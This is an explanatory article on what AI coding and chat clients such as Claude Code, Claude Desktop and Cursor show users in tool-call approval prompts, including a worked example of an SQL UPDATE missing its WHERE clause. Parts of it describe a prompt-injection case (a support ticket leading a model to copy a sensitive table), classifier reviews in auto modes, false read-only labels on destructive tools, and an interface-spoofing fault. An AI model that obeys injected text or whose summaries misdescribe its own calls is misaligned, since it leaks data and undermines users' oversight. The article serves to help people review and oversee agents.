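# What chat and coding agents show users before a tool call runs

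## What is an approval prompt, and what can it leave out?

An approval prompt is the dialog, card or line of terminal text in which an AI application asks its user to allow or refuse an action before it happens. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude Desktop typically show one before they send an email or change a record in a connected service. Coding agents, which let a language model work directly on a software project, show one before they run a command or edit a file. The application the user works in, such as Claude Code, Cursor or VS Code with GitHub Copilot, is called the client. The prompt concerns a tool call, which is the model's structured request to run a particular tool with particular arguments, such as a file path, an SQL statement or an email recipient.

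The approval prompt is often a person's last chance to compare what is about to happen with what they asked for. Models make mistakes, and they can also follow instructions in text that someone else wrote (prompt injection). The documentation for Supabase, a database hosting service, describes a case in which a customer puts instructions into a support ticket, a developer asks an assistant to read the ticket, and the model tries to copy a sensitive table into the reply. Supabase advises users to keep manual approval on and review the details of each tool call before it runs, which only helps if the prompt contains those details.

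### From the model to the screen

A language model does not run tools itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, explains that the model requests an operation, the application runs it, and the result goes back into the conversation. The request is short, and the sample in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* consists of an identifier, the tool's name and an object holding the arguments.

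The client then checks the request against its rules. A setting or saved rule may let the call through without a prompt (auto-approval), and another rule may block it. If neither applies, the client shows a prompt and waits. In an example from MUI's *Tool approval*, which documents a library of interface components, the interface receives the name `delete_files` and the full input, a path and a flag for deleting subfolders. The output stream pauses until the interface returns a decision. Mistral AI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes the same pause, but either a user or the developer's own system may answer, so an approval does not always mean that a person reviewed the call. If the call is approved, the client sends it to the tool and passes the result back to the model, which may respond with another call.

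The client has the complete arguments when it draws the prompt, because it has to send them a moment later. If the prompt leaves them out, that is because of how the client draws it. Tools that run on the model company's own servers don't follow this sequence. Anthropic runs web search and code execution this way, and the application usually receives the request and the result together, when there is nothing left to approve.

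### MCP servers and tool annotations

Many tools come from outside the client, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that connects clients to outside services. The client requests a list of tools from the program that offers them, called an MCP server. It receives each tool's name, description and expected arguments, and later sends a `tools/call` message when the model picks one. The specification page of 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), leaves the interface to the client, but recommends that clients ask for confirmation on sensitive operations and show users the inputs before calling the server, to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks. Both recommendations use the word SHOULD, which permits exceptions in specifications of this kind, so a client that hides the arguments goes against the protocol's advice without breaking a requirement. The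 November 2024 version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), already recommended confirmation prompts.

A server can also attach annotations to its tools. Since March 2025, the protocol has had four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes can be destructive, whether repeating the same call is harmless, and whether the tool reaches outside parties. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a blog post from March 2026, explains that a tool without annotations is assumed to write, to be potentially destructive and to reach outside parties. Clients mostly use the hints to decide whether to prompt at all. This is risky because the server writes its own labels and can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. If a client accepts a false label, the user sees no prompt, which is worse than seeing a misleading one. Justin Spahr-Summers,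 one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it cannot trust. The compromise requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

Annotations do little to help a user reading an approval prompt. According to the same post, no MCP client displayed them in approval prompts as of March 2026. They also describe the tool rather than each call, so a tool that can run any SQL has the same label for a harmless query as for a destructive one. The annotations group at Model Context Protocol lists as an open question whether the protocol should add annotations that change between calls.

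### One call, four renderings

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to move every customer who has not logged in since the start of 2024 to the free plan, and to do it in the test database. The agent has a connection to Supabase's MCP server, which offers a tool for running raw SQL, `execute_sql`. PolicyLayer's *execute_sql*, a catalogue page from a company that sells controls for tool calls, lists two arguments for it, `query` and `project_id`. With an invented project and table, the model's call might look like this:

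```json
{
  "name": "execute_sql",
  "arguments": {
    "project_id": "shop-test",
    "query": "UPDATE customers\nSET plan = 'free'\nWHERE last_login < '2024-01-01';"
  }
}
```

The mark `\n` stands for a line break, so the statement has three lines: the table, the new value, and the condition that picks the rows. Most of the risk is in the condition. Crunchy Data's *Updating Data*, a copy of a chapter from the PostgreSQL database manual, explains that an UPDATE with no WHERE clause changes every row in the table. The statement is still valid SQL without its third line, so the database would run it without an error, and the shop's records would then show no paying customers.

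A client can display this call in roughly four ways. The most complete is to show the raw arguments, as JSON or in a tidier layout. The developer can then notice that the condition is missing, the comparison sign is reversed, or the project is the live shop rather than the test copy. This still takes careful reading. JSON puts the three lines of SQL on one line, with the WHERE clause at the end, where a narrow window is most likely to cut it off.

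A collapsed view keeps the same information behind a click. Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025), guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for people who design such dialogs, recommends putting a tool call's name in the title, a short description below it, and the arguments in an expandable section. The same page, in its September 2026 revision, recommends showing a long command in full in a code block. This difference is odd because an SQL statement sent through an MCP tool can do as much damage as a shell command, yet the user has to expand a section to see it. Someone who approves dozens of calls a day is unlikely to open each one.

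Some prompts show only summary text, which describes the call in words. "Move inactive customers to the free plan" would be a fair summary of the sample, but it would look just as fair above the version with no WHERE clause. The summary could help the developer catch a misunderstanding of the task, such as the wrong plan, but probably not a mistake in the SQL.

The simplest approval prompt shows only the tool's name, with buttons to allow or refuse the call. A query that counts customers and an UPDATE that changes all of them produce identical prompts if they run through the same tool. About the only mistake a user can catch is the choice of the wrong tool, such as an unexpected call to `apply_migration`, which Supabase provides for changing a database's structure.

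| Mistake in the call | Raw arguments in view | Collapsed view | Summary text only | Tool name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Yes | Yes | If the text names the tool | Yes |
| Live project in place of the test project | Yes, if the user knows the identifier | After a click | If the text mentions the project | No |
| Missing WHERE condition | Yes | After a click | Only if the text says which rows change | No |
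| Comparison sign reversed | Yes, on a careful reading | After a click | Unlikely | No |

Even the fullest rendering of a tool call's arguments can leave out information that matters. According to PostgreSQL's reference page, an UPDATE changes all rows that satisfy its condition, so the number of rows changed depends on the data. Supabase recommends tying the connection to a single project, after which the tool no longer takes a `project_id`. This is safer, but the arguments then don't show which database is about to change. Supabase also has a read-only mode in which the sample UPDATE would fail, though its arguments would be the same.

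The server may add its own dialog. *Supabase MCP Server*, a copy of Supabase's documentation hosted by the company Snap, describes how the server can pause a call that the client has already sent if it detects destructive SQL, and have the client ask the user a question. The question appears only in clients that support it, some clients let a rule answer it automatically, and the documentation warns that the server's check may miss destructive operations.

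### Six questions for every client

Real prompts mix these renderings, often within one client, so a comparison has to take them apart. Six questions do most of the work.

1. Does the prompt name both the tool and its server? Two servers may each offer a tool with the name `search`. Model Context Protocol recommends that clients tell them apart with a prefix, and cautions that a server's own name may not be unique. Names can also arrive late: a Cursor staff member explained in the forum thread *MCP Tool permission misses tool name*, about version 2.0.18 of October 2025, that the prompt could display a generic placeholder until the real name loaded.

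2. Are the arguments in view, behind a click or absent? The answer may differ between commands, file edits and MCP tools, as it does in the AWS guidance.

3. Who wrote the summary text? It may be the client, the tool's supplier or the model. A client can build its text from the actual arguments. A supplier usually writes in advance: the description that PolicyLayer reproduces for `execute_sql` begins "Executes raw SQL in the Postgres database", which is true of every call and informative about none. In the tool builder that Spring AI Community's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval* documents, the tool's author writes the approval question and can insert the arguments through a placeholder. Text from the model is specific to the call, but the model produces it separately from the arguments. In Anthropic's weather example the model announces that it will check the weather in San Francisco, while the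 call beside that sentence also sets the unit to Celsius. The omission is harmless there. With the sample UPDATE, a model that believes it has written the condition will describe a statement that has one.

4. What happens to long values? The client may wrap them, put them in a scrolling box or cut them off. In the sample statement the first two lines take up 34 characters, so a prompt that stopped there would look the same with the WHERE clause and without it.

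5. Can the user edit the call? The AWS pattern offers only approval or refusal. Tabularis' *MCP Approval Gates*, the documentation of a database program, describes an approval window in which the user can change the query first, and the program's log then records the edited version as the one that ran. The developer in the example could type in the missing condition and carry on.

6. What does a broader approval cover? Cloudscape Design System distinguishes permission for one call, for the current chat and for all chats. The two wider permissions apply to every later call of the same tool, whatever its arguments. A developer who allows `execute_sql` for the chat while looking at a harmless query has also allowed the UPDATE, and will see no prompt when it comes.

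### Which evidence to believe

The source code of the released version is the strongest evidence for what a prompt displays, because it determines which fields the client shows and where it cuts them off. However, this code is available only for open-source clients, and a setting that the vendor controls remotely can still change the result. For closed products, the best substitute is a staff reply that confirms a behaviour in a named version, ideally after the staff member has reproduced it. Release notes are the next best source because they link a change to a version and often a date, but they leave out faults the vendor has not noticed.

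Several user reports of the same display, with version numbers and from different operating systems, are hard to dismiss, but a single report may reflect an unusual setting or a misreading. Vendor documentation is the weakest evidence of what a shipped prompt looked like, though it is often the best source for things no single prompt shows, such as what a saved approval covers. It usually describes the intended design, frequently without a version number, and it can lag behind changes to the interface. In July 2026, Cursor's documentation told users to click an arrow to see a tool's arguments, but the prompt in version 3.12.17 had no arrow. A staff member later confirmed the mismatch in the forum thread *Can not see call args in mcp tool calls*.

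Frequent releases make this worse. The build details that users posted in that thread cover five minor versions of Cursor in 26 days, from 3.11.19 (12 July 2026) to 3.15.12 (7 August). A description with no version or date could apply to any of them, so if it conflicts with a confirmed report about a particular version, the report is the better guide to what users of that version saw.

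## What do Claude Code and Claude Desktop show?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs in a terminal, in a VS Code extension and in the Code tab of Claude Desktop. Claude Desktop also has ordinary chats, in which Claude can use connectors (links to outside services such as email or a database) and MCP servers running on the user's computer. Anthropic provides good documentation of the prompt Claude Code shows before it runs a shell command. Much less is certain about the prompts for Claude Code's other tools, and the least is certain about the connector prompt in a Claude Desktop chat.

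Many Claude Code users rarely see a prompt. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), checked against version 2.1.322 of 12 November 2026, lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan since version 2.1.283. In auto mode, a separate model called the classifier reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. In Manual mode, the client asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The prompts described below are from Manual mode unless stated otherwise. Users in auto mode can still get a prompt for a particular tool or command by writing an "ask" rule for it.

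### Shell commands

The 31 October 2026 version of Anthropic's permissions documentation includes a picture of the prompt for `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests. The prompt is titled "Bash command", after the program that interprets the command. Under the title, it shows the description "Run the test suite", the command, and the line "This command requires approval", in that order. The user can allow the command once, allow it and save a rule for `npm test *`, allow it and switch to auto mode, or refuse. The option to switch modes does not appear on every prompt.

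Users can therefore see the raw argument without clicking, with a description above it. Anthropic does not say who wrote the description in that picture, but it was almost certainly Claude, because a fixed label from the client would not match one command so closely. The description adds little for `npm test`. It is more useful above a long chain of commands, though users are also less likely to notice there if it leaves something out.

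According to Soldani, a user can press Ctrl+E on supported Bash and PowerShell prompts to get a second description, which explains the command and its risk without running it. This should help when the command includes an unfamiliar option.

The client adds its own warnings, and these can be wrong too. Before version 2.1.326, some prompts showed the warning "Dangerous rm operation" above commands that contained no `rm`, the Unix command for deleting files. The commands themselves were shown correctly. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies Anthropic's release notes and first recorded this version on 17 November 2026, attributes the fault to commands that Claude Code could not read reliably. A false warning is safer than a missing one, but users who see several will probably start to ignore the real ones.

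The "Tab to amend" option in the prompt's footer opens a comment field but doesn't let the user edit the command. If the user chooses Yes and adds a comment, Claude Code runs the command first and passes the comment to Claude after the result. If the user chooses No, Claude receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and continues working. Anyone who wants a different command therefore has to refuse this one. Soldani recommends refusing with a comment that proposes a safer alternative.

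Claude Code used to display `sed -i`, a shell command that changes a file in place by applying a text pattern, as a simulated file edit. In a changelog entry dated 22 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave it the standard Bash prompt and made it run as written. The wording suggests that the client had previously applied the simulated edit itself. The prompt now shows the command that will run, which is better for checking a call exactly. However, users lost a readable preview of the result, so those who cannot read `sed` patterns have less information for judging the call. Users also can no longer undo these edits with `/rewind`, Claude Code's command for restoring earlier states.

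### File edits

The most useful display for a file edit is a diff, which marks the lines that will be removed and the lines that will replace them. The client can build one from the existing file and Claude's proposed text, without a written description of the change. Anthropic's release notes mention diffs, file previews and a permission prompt that displays newly created files. The permissions documentation has no picture of a file prompt, so the arrangement of path and diff in the terminal is less certain than the layout of the Bash prompt.

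In a connected editor, the user can change the proposal before accepting it. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) records that, since version 2.1.110 (15 April 2026), the file-writing tool has informed Claude when the user does this. This is the only documented case in which a Claude Code user can correct a tool call's argument directly instead of asking for a new call. Without this notice, Claude may continue to work from its own version of the file for the rest of the session.

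Since version 2.1.105 (13 April 2026), Claude Code has truncated long single-line writes, which previously ran across many screens. Anthropic's example is minified JSON, a data file with its line breaks removed, so that the whole file is often one line. The entry for that version refers only to the interface in general, so it is unclear whether the truncation affects the approval prompt, the transcript (the running record of the session) or both. If it affects the prompt, a user could approve a file after seeing only its beginning. Reading such a change in the editor's diff is safer.

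Version 2.1.326 fixed three more problems with these displays. Long new files could freeze the screen for several seconds when they appeared in the permission prompt. Code in diffs and previews could be invisible if the colour theme did not match the terminal's background. A diff could also count the notice "No newline at end of file" as a line of code, which shifted the numbers of the lines after it. The invisible code was the most serious problem because users could not read the displayed change, though an empty-looking diff is likely to make them suspicious.

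### Web fetches and MCP tools

Claude Code retrieves web pages with a tool called WebFetch, whose main argument is the address. The documentation doesn't include a picture of the WebFetch permission prompt. The prompt has no comment field, and a permanent approval covers a domain rather than a single page. A user who permanently approves one page of a documentation site has also approved every later address on it. Those addresses will no longer appear in a prompt, though they can carry information such as a search term.

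Such an approval may also apply beyond WebFetch. Claude Code has an optional sandbox that uses the operating system to restrict what shell commands can access, and an allow rule for a WebFetch domain adds that domain to the sandbox's permitted list. Approvals are presumably saved as these rules, since Anthropic describes them as approvals for a domain. If so, a saved approval to read a page would also give sandboxed shell commands access to the site, which the user may not expect from a prompt about fetching.

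From 3 November 2026, the client also asked the user before a web or shell call sent their account email address to the network. On 9 November, Anthropic narrowed the check so that it refuses one kind of shell command outright and no longer interrupts other work with a prompt.

The prompt for an MCP tool is the least documented of the four. It has Yes and No options that accept comments. Permission rules use the tool's full name, `mcp__server__tool`, which identifies both the server and the tool. The prompt may show a different name, because Anthropic warns that the label in the dialog can differ from the name that rules require. Anthropic's example is a built-in tool, labelled Stop Task in the transcript but named `TaskStop` in rules. Claude Code accepts a rule that uses the label but never matches it, although it shows a warning at startup for deny and ask rules.

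The full name can also show where a tool came from. Tools that Claude Code fetches from a user's claude.ai connectors have names beginning `mcp__claude_ai_`, which distinguishes them from tools on a server the user set up locally. However, the client replaces spaces and full stops in server names with underscores, so servers called `my.server` and `my server` would both become `my_server`. Version 2.1.326 fixed a related fault in which a search for a tool by its exact name sometimes loaded another server's tool. The entry for that fix states that users may have to approve the tool again, but not what the prompt displayed when the wrong tool loaded.

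The documentation is unclear on whether an MCP tool's arguments appear in full by default. Anthropic advises users to start Claude Code with the `--verbose` option to see the exact parameter names and values in each tool call. This suggests that the normal display sometimes omits them, but Anthropic does not specify whether the option changes the approval prompt or only the transcript. Without `--verbose`, the approval prompt may not show the whole call.

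### What a saved approval covers

Claude Code offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can display everything the approval would allow. Otherwise, the user can only approve the call once or write a rule by hand. This is sensible, but users need to read the rule as well as the command to see how much they are allowing. In the Bash example, the command is `npm test`, but the rule is `npm test *`, where the asterisk stands for any text.

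| Call | What the lasting approval covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Shell command | Commands that match the pattern in the option | Permanently, throughout the repository |
| File edit | File changes | Until the session ends |
| Web fetch | Every address on the domain | Permanently, throughout the repository |
| MCP tool | The named tool with any arguments (inferred from the rule format) | Not specified |

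For shell commands, the client saves the rule in a settings file at the root of the Git repository. The rule applies to later sessions anywhere in that repository, including separate working copies (worktrees). Claude Code ignores certain harmless wrappers when it compares a command with a rule, so a rule for `npm test *` also covers `timeout 30 npm test`, which stops the tests after thirty seconds. The client checks separately where a command writes its output, so the rule does not let the command write to arbitrary files.

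When a user permanently approves a chain of commands, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each command that needs approval. For example, approving `git status && npm test` saves a rule only for `npm test`, because `git status` only reads data and needs no approval. A later chain that combines `npm test` with another command can still trigger a prompt. Saving separate rules is much safer than saving the whole chain as a single pattern, but one approval can add up to five rules to the settings.

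The `/permissions` command lists each saved rule and the settings file it came from. Until version 2.1.326, a rule added at a prompt could look saved when Claude Code had failed to write the settings file. The likely result was another prompt in a later session, not an unwanted approval. The terminal now shows a warning that names the file.

File prompts had a more dangerous fault before version 2.1.235. If a user typed a comment and pressed Shift+Tab, the keypress approved the action for the rest of the session and Claude Code discarded the comment. If the comment was "keep the old licence header", the edit would go ahead without that instruction, and later edits would go ahead without a prompt. Shift+Tab now closes the comment field. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.235 Major Updates*, dates the release to 18 August 2026 and reports testing the new behaviour.

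The comment field changed again in November. According to the October documentation, if a user hid a comment with Tab and then chose the option it belonged to, Claude still received the comment. Version 2.1.326 fixed this as a bug, so hidden comments are no longer sent.

### Terminal, editor and desktop app

Claude Desktop includes a copy of the Claude Code terminal program, so the Code tab's permission system is largely the same. The clearest documented difference in what users can do at a prompt is the ability to edit the diff in a connected editor. Other differences affect whether users get a prompt at all.

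One of them involves bypass mode, which skips ordinary prompts and which Anthropic recommends only for isolated machines. Claude Code still asked users in this mode before dangerous uses of `rm` and `rmdir`, which delete files and folders. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic changed this in the Desktop app and in VS Code. The client now refuses the command immediately and gives Claude a hint about rewriting it, so that an unattended session can continue. The entry does not cover the terminal, where Claude Code presumably still asks.

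The VS Code extension and the terminal can also start in different modes. Soldani explains that the extension first checks its own setting and then the mode the user last picked, while the terminal first checks for a launch option and then for a default in the settings files. A developer who uses both on one project may get prompts in the editor and none in the terminal without changing any permission rule.

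When several agents work at once, a permission prompt needs to show which one made the request. Claude Code can delegate part of a task to a subagent, a separate run of the model with its own instructions. In a weekly digest from late June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that permission prompts from background subagents now appear in the main session. Previously, when a background subagent's call needed permission, the client refused it automatically. The dialog names the agent that made the request, and pressing Esc refuses only that call. Without the name, a user could easily mistake a background task's request for the next step in the conversation on the screen.

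Agent view, the overview of running sessions, shows less. According to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.205*, its rows now show a headline written by a classifier instead of the raw text of the tool call. When a session is waiting on the user, a preview panel shows the exact request. Like the collapsed views described earlier, this makes a list of ten sessions easier to scan, but a headline is a poor basis for approval, so the user should open the panel before answering.

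### Claude Desktop's connector prompt

Anthropic's *Desktop changelog* (2026) states that in version 1.6259.0 of the desktop app, released on 5 May 2026, "Always allow" permissions for tools now persist after a restart and display their scope (the cases in which they apply). The entry implies that these permissions were previously lost at each restart. It does not give the wording of the scope label or list the possible scopes.

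This change rightly combines persistent permissions with labels that state their scope. If permissions expire overnight, an overly broad approval causes trouble for a day at most. Once approvals persist, the user has to find and remove the broad one, which is much easier when its label states its scope. A scope such as "this project" would still not specify which arguments the approval covers.

The *Desktop changelog* covers only the app's Claude Code features, so what it shows about the Code tab may not apply to ordinary chats in the same app. Claude Code's permissions documentation describes a different prompt from the connector prompt in a chat. These sources therefore don't establish whether the connector prompt shows the tool, the server and the arguments, whether the arguments start collapsed, or what each approval button covers.

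Version 1.6889.0 of the desktop app, released on 8 May 2026, made the connector details panel show "the command and arguments" in certain deployments managed by a company's administrators. These values start a local MCP server and stay the same from one tool call to the next. A screenshot of this settings panel is therefore not evidence that the approval prompt displays an SQL statement or an email recipient. The same release fixed a bug that stopped the app from enforcing administrators' policies for individual MCP tools in some types of session.

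Cowork, a third part of the desktop app, has its own versions of the shell and web tools, and its shell tool is named `mcp__workspace__bash`. A rule that blocks Claude Code's entire Bash tool also blocks Cowork's version, but a rule that allows Bash does not carry over, so a user who has permanently approved a command in the Code tab may have to approve it again in Cowork. This takes a little time, but it prevents an approval given in one part of the app from taking effect in another without the user noticing.

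An organisation can also require a prompt by setting a claude.ai connector tool to "ask". If the setting reaches the Claude Code session, the client asks before every call of that tool, even in auto mode and bypass mode, and regardless of the user's allow rules. The setting does not guarantee what the prompt will show.

Claude offers fewer approval choices in Slack. Since 14 October 2026, connector actions that need approval there have brought up a private card with two options, "Allow once" and "Deny". Other people in the conversation see only that Claude is waiting. The card offers no lasting approval, so it does not need to explain how far an approval extends. It is unclear from the announcement whether the card shows the tool call's arguments.

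### Other corrections in the release notes

The table lists further corrections to what users saw before or around an approval, from releases in April, October and November 2026. It is not a complete history of the product. Several of the faults were in the transcript, which users often look at to understand why a prompt has appeared.

| Release | What Anthropic corrected |
|---|---|
| 2.1.113, 17 April | The transcript did not show the full text of multi-line commands that began with a comment |
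| 2.1.114, 18 April | The permission dialog crashed when a member of an agent team requested a tool |
| 30 October | The list of recently blocked calls could approve a call that the user could not read in full |
| 2.1.326, November | Collapsed lines read "Ran" or "Called" while the client was still asking for permission |
| 2.1.326, November | The transcript described some commands that delete or overwrite files as a search or a read |
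| 2.1.326, November | Fullscreen mode gave no sign of a waiting prompt to a user who had scrolled up |
| 2.1.326, November | Browser requests relayed from a terminal to claude.ai now name the site on which Claude wants to act |

The April fix for commands that begin with a comment is the only one Anthropic describes in security terms, as closing a way to spoof the interface. The shell ignores comments, so if a comment is the only visible line of a command, it can completely misdescribe the rest. Other problems with long commands and concealed text involve different faults, as does the symbolic-link warning, where the prompt shows the path a write would actually reach.

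The 30 October correction goes further than the others because it changed what users can approve as well as what the screen displays. Users can approve calls from the list of recently blocked calls, but now only if the whole call fits on the screen, so a terminal window that is too short also prevents approval. This is stricter than most approval prompts. It makes the client responsible for showing the arguments, whereas a scrolling box would leave users to look for them. The changelog entry covers only this list, so ordinary prompts may not work the same way.

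In Claude Code, a hook is a program that a user or company adds to run at certain points, such as before a tool call. Hooks can rewrite the call's arguments, so the command that runs may legitimately differ from the one Claude requested. One type of hook runs before the permission prompt, so the prompt should show the rewritten arguments, although this is an inference from the order of events. Before a fix in version 2.1.110, Claude Code did not check arguments rewritten by another type of hook against the user's deny rules.

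### The sample UPDATE in both clients

In the earlier example, Claude tries to move inactive customers to the free plan through Supabase's `execute_sql` tool. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier would normally determine whether the call runs, and the developer might never see the SQL. If the developer has connected the server under the name `supabase`, an ask rule for `mcp__supabase__execute_sql` would bring the prompt back. In Manual mode, the prompt would probably appear without an ask rule, with the contents below.

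| Question about the prompt | Answer for Claude Code, October 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Does it identify the tool and server? | Probably, though the label may differ from the name in rules | Inferred |
| Does it contain the whole `query` and the `project_id`? | Uncertain by default; `--verbose` makes exact values available, though perhaps outside the prompt | Partly documented |
| Does it include a description of this call? | Uncertain; Anthropic pictures one only for Bash | Not established |
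| Can the developer correct the SQL in the prompt? | Probably not; the prompt has a comment field | Inferred |
| Would a lasting approval cover other queries? | Yes, because an allow rule for an MCP tool cannot specify an argument | Inferred from the rule format |

If the developer notices that the WHERE condition is missing, they have to choose No and add the comment "only customers who have not logged in since 2024". It would be natural to choose Yes and add the same comment, but Claude Code would then run the faulty UPDATE first and deliver the comment afterwards, when every customer was already on the free plan.

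Claude could also run the statement through `psql`, PostgreSQL's command-line program, with the same effect on the database. The call would then use the Bash prompt, which shows the SQL as part of the command and lets the user press Ctrl+E for an explanation. For a developer who wants to check each statement, the shell is currently better documented than a dedicated database tool, though the dedicated tool may look like the more careful choice.

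From version 1.6259.0 on, Claude Desktop's Code tab would show the scope of an "Always allow" permission for `execute_sql`. That label could help the developer avoid approving the tool for other projects, but it probably wouldn't reveal that the permission covers every SQL statement. It is not established whether the prompt in an ordinary chat would show the UPDATE. To find out safely, the developer can first ask Claude to count the rows in a test table and, before allowing the call, check whether the prompt shows that query.

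## What does Cursor show, and why did arguments disappear in 2026?

Cursor, made by Anysphere, is a code editor with a built-in agent. According to its documentation, the approval prompt for MCP tools hides the arguments until the user clicks an arrow. For about a month in the summer of 2026, the arrow was missing, and users had to allow or refuse calls without seeing what the agent would send. Staff attributed the fault to a change in how Cursor displays tool calls. Most of the evidence comes from Cursor's public forum, where users report faults and staff sometimes reply.

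### The MCP prompt

By default, Cursor asks before it uses an MCP tool, and the user can click the arrow beside the tool's name to see the arguments. The 24 November 2026 version of Cursor's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes this design, and Cursor's *What is MCP?* had the same wording in September 2025. In Cursor's *Model Context Protocol*, an older page from 2025, the user expands the message to see the arguments. After a call has run, the chat shows the arguments and the response in expandable views.

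Users remember the older prompt slightly differently. The user who opened the main forum thread about the fault wrote that, in the months before version 3.10, the prompt displayed arguments incompletely and users could only copy them. Another user, in the thread *Reading content of mcp tool calls*, remembered seeing the command in a code block. If the first user is right, it would have been easy to miss the end of a long argument, such as a WHERE clause at the end of an SQL statement, even before arguments disappeared altogether.

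The prompt offers few choices for the scope of an approval. In spring 2026, a user's request, *Per-chat session approval for MCP tools*, described two options, "Run", which allows one call, and "Allowlist MCP Tool", which permanently allows the tool in every chat. By version 3.12.17, another user listed the buttons as Skip, Always Run and Run. According to a mid-2026 reply, apparently from staff, in *Granular approval options for terminal commands and MCP tool calls*, the allowlist can cover one tool or every tool on a server, but users cannot choose between these in the prompt. In both cases, the approval applies regardless of the call's arguments.

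After the user approves a call, the server may trigger a second dialog. Cursor supports elicitation, the MCP feature that lets a server request input from the user, so Supabase's question about destructive SQL could appear at that point.

### Shell commands and file edits

Cursor runs many commands in a sandbox without a prompt. Cursor's *Terminal*, as of May 2026, lists three choices for a command that fails because of the sandbox's restrictions: skip it, run it without the sandbox, or add it to the allowlist, which also approves it for future use. Cursor also tells the user when a command needs to run outside the sandbox and asks for approval. The page doesn't specify whether the prompt shows a long command in full or adds a description.

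It is harder to tell what Cursor shows before a file edit, because the settings have changed. Its Ask Every Time mode required approval for all tools, including file writes, but Cursor deprecated it in version 3.5, released on 22 May 2026. The current modes, described in Cursor's *Run Modes*, apply to shell commands, MCP tools and web fetches, so an ordinary edit inside the project probably doesn't bring up a prompt. Separate protections can still require approval before the agent deletes a file, or before it creates or changes one outside the project. Cursor does not document whether those prompts include a diff. CVE-2026-50549 instead concerns whether the path in a prompt matches the file that the agent writes.

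The clearest description of a file prompt is for file reads. Version 3.23, released on 1 October 2026, added a setting that makes Cursor ask before the agent reads a file outside the project. The approval card shows the full path and the reason for asking. This is a good prompt because the path is most of what a user needs to judge a read request. But few people are likely to see it, because by default the agent can read outside files without asking.

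### Allowlist and Auto-review

Cursor's mode determines which calls need the user's approval. In Allowlist mode, calls on the list run immediately, supported shell commands can run in the sandbox, and the rest need approval. An empty list reproduces the old Ask Every Time behaviour. Run Everything removes the prompts. Cloud agents, which run on machines other than the user's, never require approval.

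Auto-review has been the recommended default since version 3.6, released on 29 May 2026. It handles a call in this order:

1. If the call is on the allowlist, it runs.
2. If it is a shell command that can work inside the sandbox, it runs there.
3. Otherwise, a classifier, as in Claude Code's auto mode, reviews it and either lets it run or blocks it.
4. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent can look for another approach. If the agent decides that the original action still makes sense, Cursor shows the user a prompt.

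The sandbox only covers shell commands, so the classifier reviews every MCP call that is not on the allowlist. For the sample UPDATE, the developer would see a prompt only if the classifier blocked the call and the agent persisted. Such prompts are uncommon. Cursor reported in a blog post about the feature that the classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at least once.

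Users in Auto-review therefore have fewer prompts to read, which should help them pay attention to each one. But the remaining prompts are mostly for calls the classifier has already flagged, so these users need to see the arguments more than someone who approves every routine query. The classifier may also have more information than the user, because as of November 2026 it can read files on the user's machine to judge a call, including a script that a command would run.

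Cursor has been open about Auto-review's limits. Its announcement, *Auto-review Run Mode*, described the classifier as a convenience and recommended Allowlist for strict control. In July 2026, a heading in Cursor's *Run Modes* called Auto-review "not a security boundary". By November the heading was gone, but the page still warned that the classifier could allow a call the user would have blocked.

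Users can write instructions in plain English, such as one to ask for approval before running any AWS command. These instructions make the classifier more likely to block a call, but they don't guarantee a prompt. A developer who wants to see every `execute_sql` call can instead use Allowlist mode and leave the tool off the list.

In the thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a user reported that Cursor kept switching from Allowlist to Auto-review. Someone replied that the approval card for shell commands has an "Enable Auto-review" box, ticked by default, and that clicking Run or pressing Enter while it is ticked changes the mode. Another user objected in *Run mode not respected*. Someone there, apparently a staff member, conceded that the box "isn't clear enough on consent" but said that risky commands would still go through safety checks.

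Auto-review covers MCP tools as well as commands, so a developer who approves `npm test` without noticing the ticked box also changes who reviews the next `execute_sql` call. The developer can untick the box before clicking Run, or choose "Stop suggesting Auto-review" from the card's menu.

### The regression in versions 3.10 to 3.15

The first complaints in *Can not see call args in mcp tool calls* came from users of version 3.10. One had custom tools that moved and deleted files, and could no longer see which arguments the agent was passing to them. Another, on 3.10.20, suspected that the change happened earlier and asked for a toggle to show the arguments again. Without one, the user wrote, they could either "approve and pray" or refuse the call and ask the agent to explain itself.

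A staff member reproduced the fault and confirmed that a recent change to how Cursor rendered tool calls had stopped it from displaying MCP arguments. The approval prompt no longer showed them at all. The staff member called the toggle the right direction but gave no date.

A user of Cursor 3.11.19 described the prompt in more detail in *Execute_sql not showing SQL code for review*. The prompt read "running execute_sql in supabase", which identified the tool and the server, but clicking on it did nothing. The user could open the SQL only after it had run. Staff confirmed this and said it was an unintended regression (a fault introduced by an update). So Cursor still had the arguments but did not show them when the user had to decide whether to approve the call.

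A user of Cursor 3.12.17 had already tried the "Detailed" setting for tool calls in the conversation, but staff explained that it affected only how Cursor grouped completed calls in the transcript. Another user of the same version found the fault in both Allowlist and Auto-review modes and ruled out a particular server as the cause. Users continued to report the fault through three more minor versions.

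| Version and build date | What users reported | What staff confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.10, no date given | No arguments in the MCP prompt | Reproduced the fault and attributed it to a rendering change |
| 3.11.19, 12 July | SQL available only after the call | Known regression; details return after the call |
| 3.12.17, 17 July | Tool name and buttons only, on Windows and macOS | Reproduced the fault; the "Detailed" setting does not help |
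| 3.13.25, 28 July | Fault still present | No statement about this version |
| 3.14.7, 30 July | Fault still present on macOS and Ubuntu | Not resolved in 3.14.x; no timeline |
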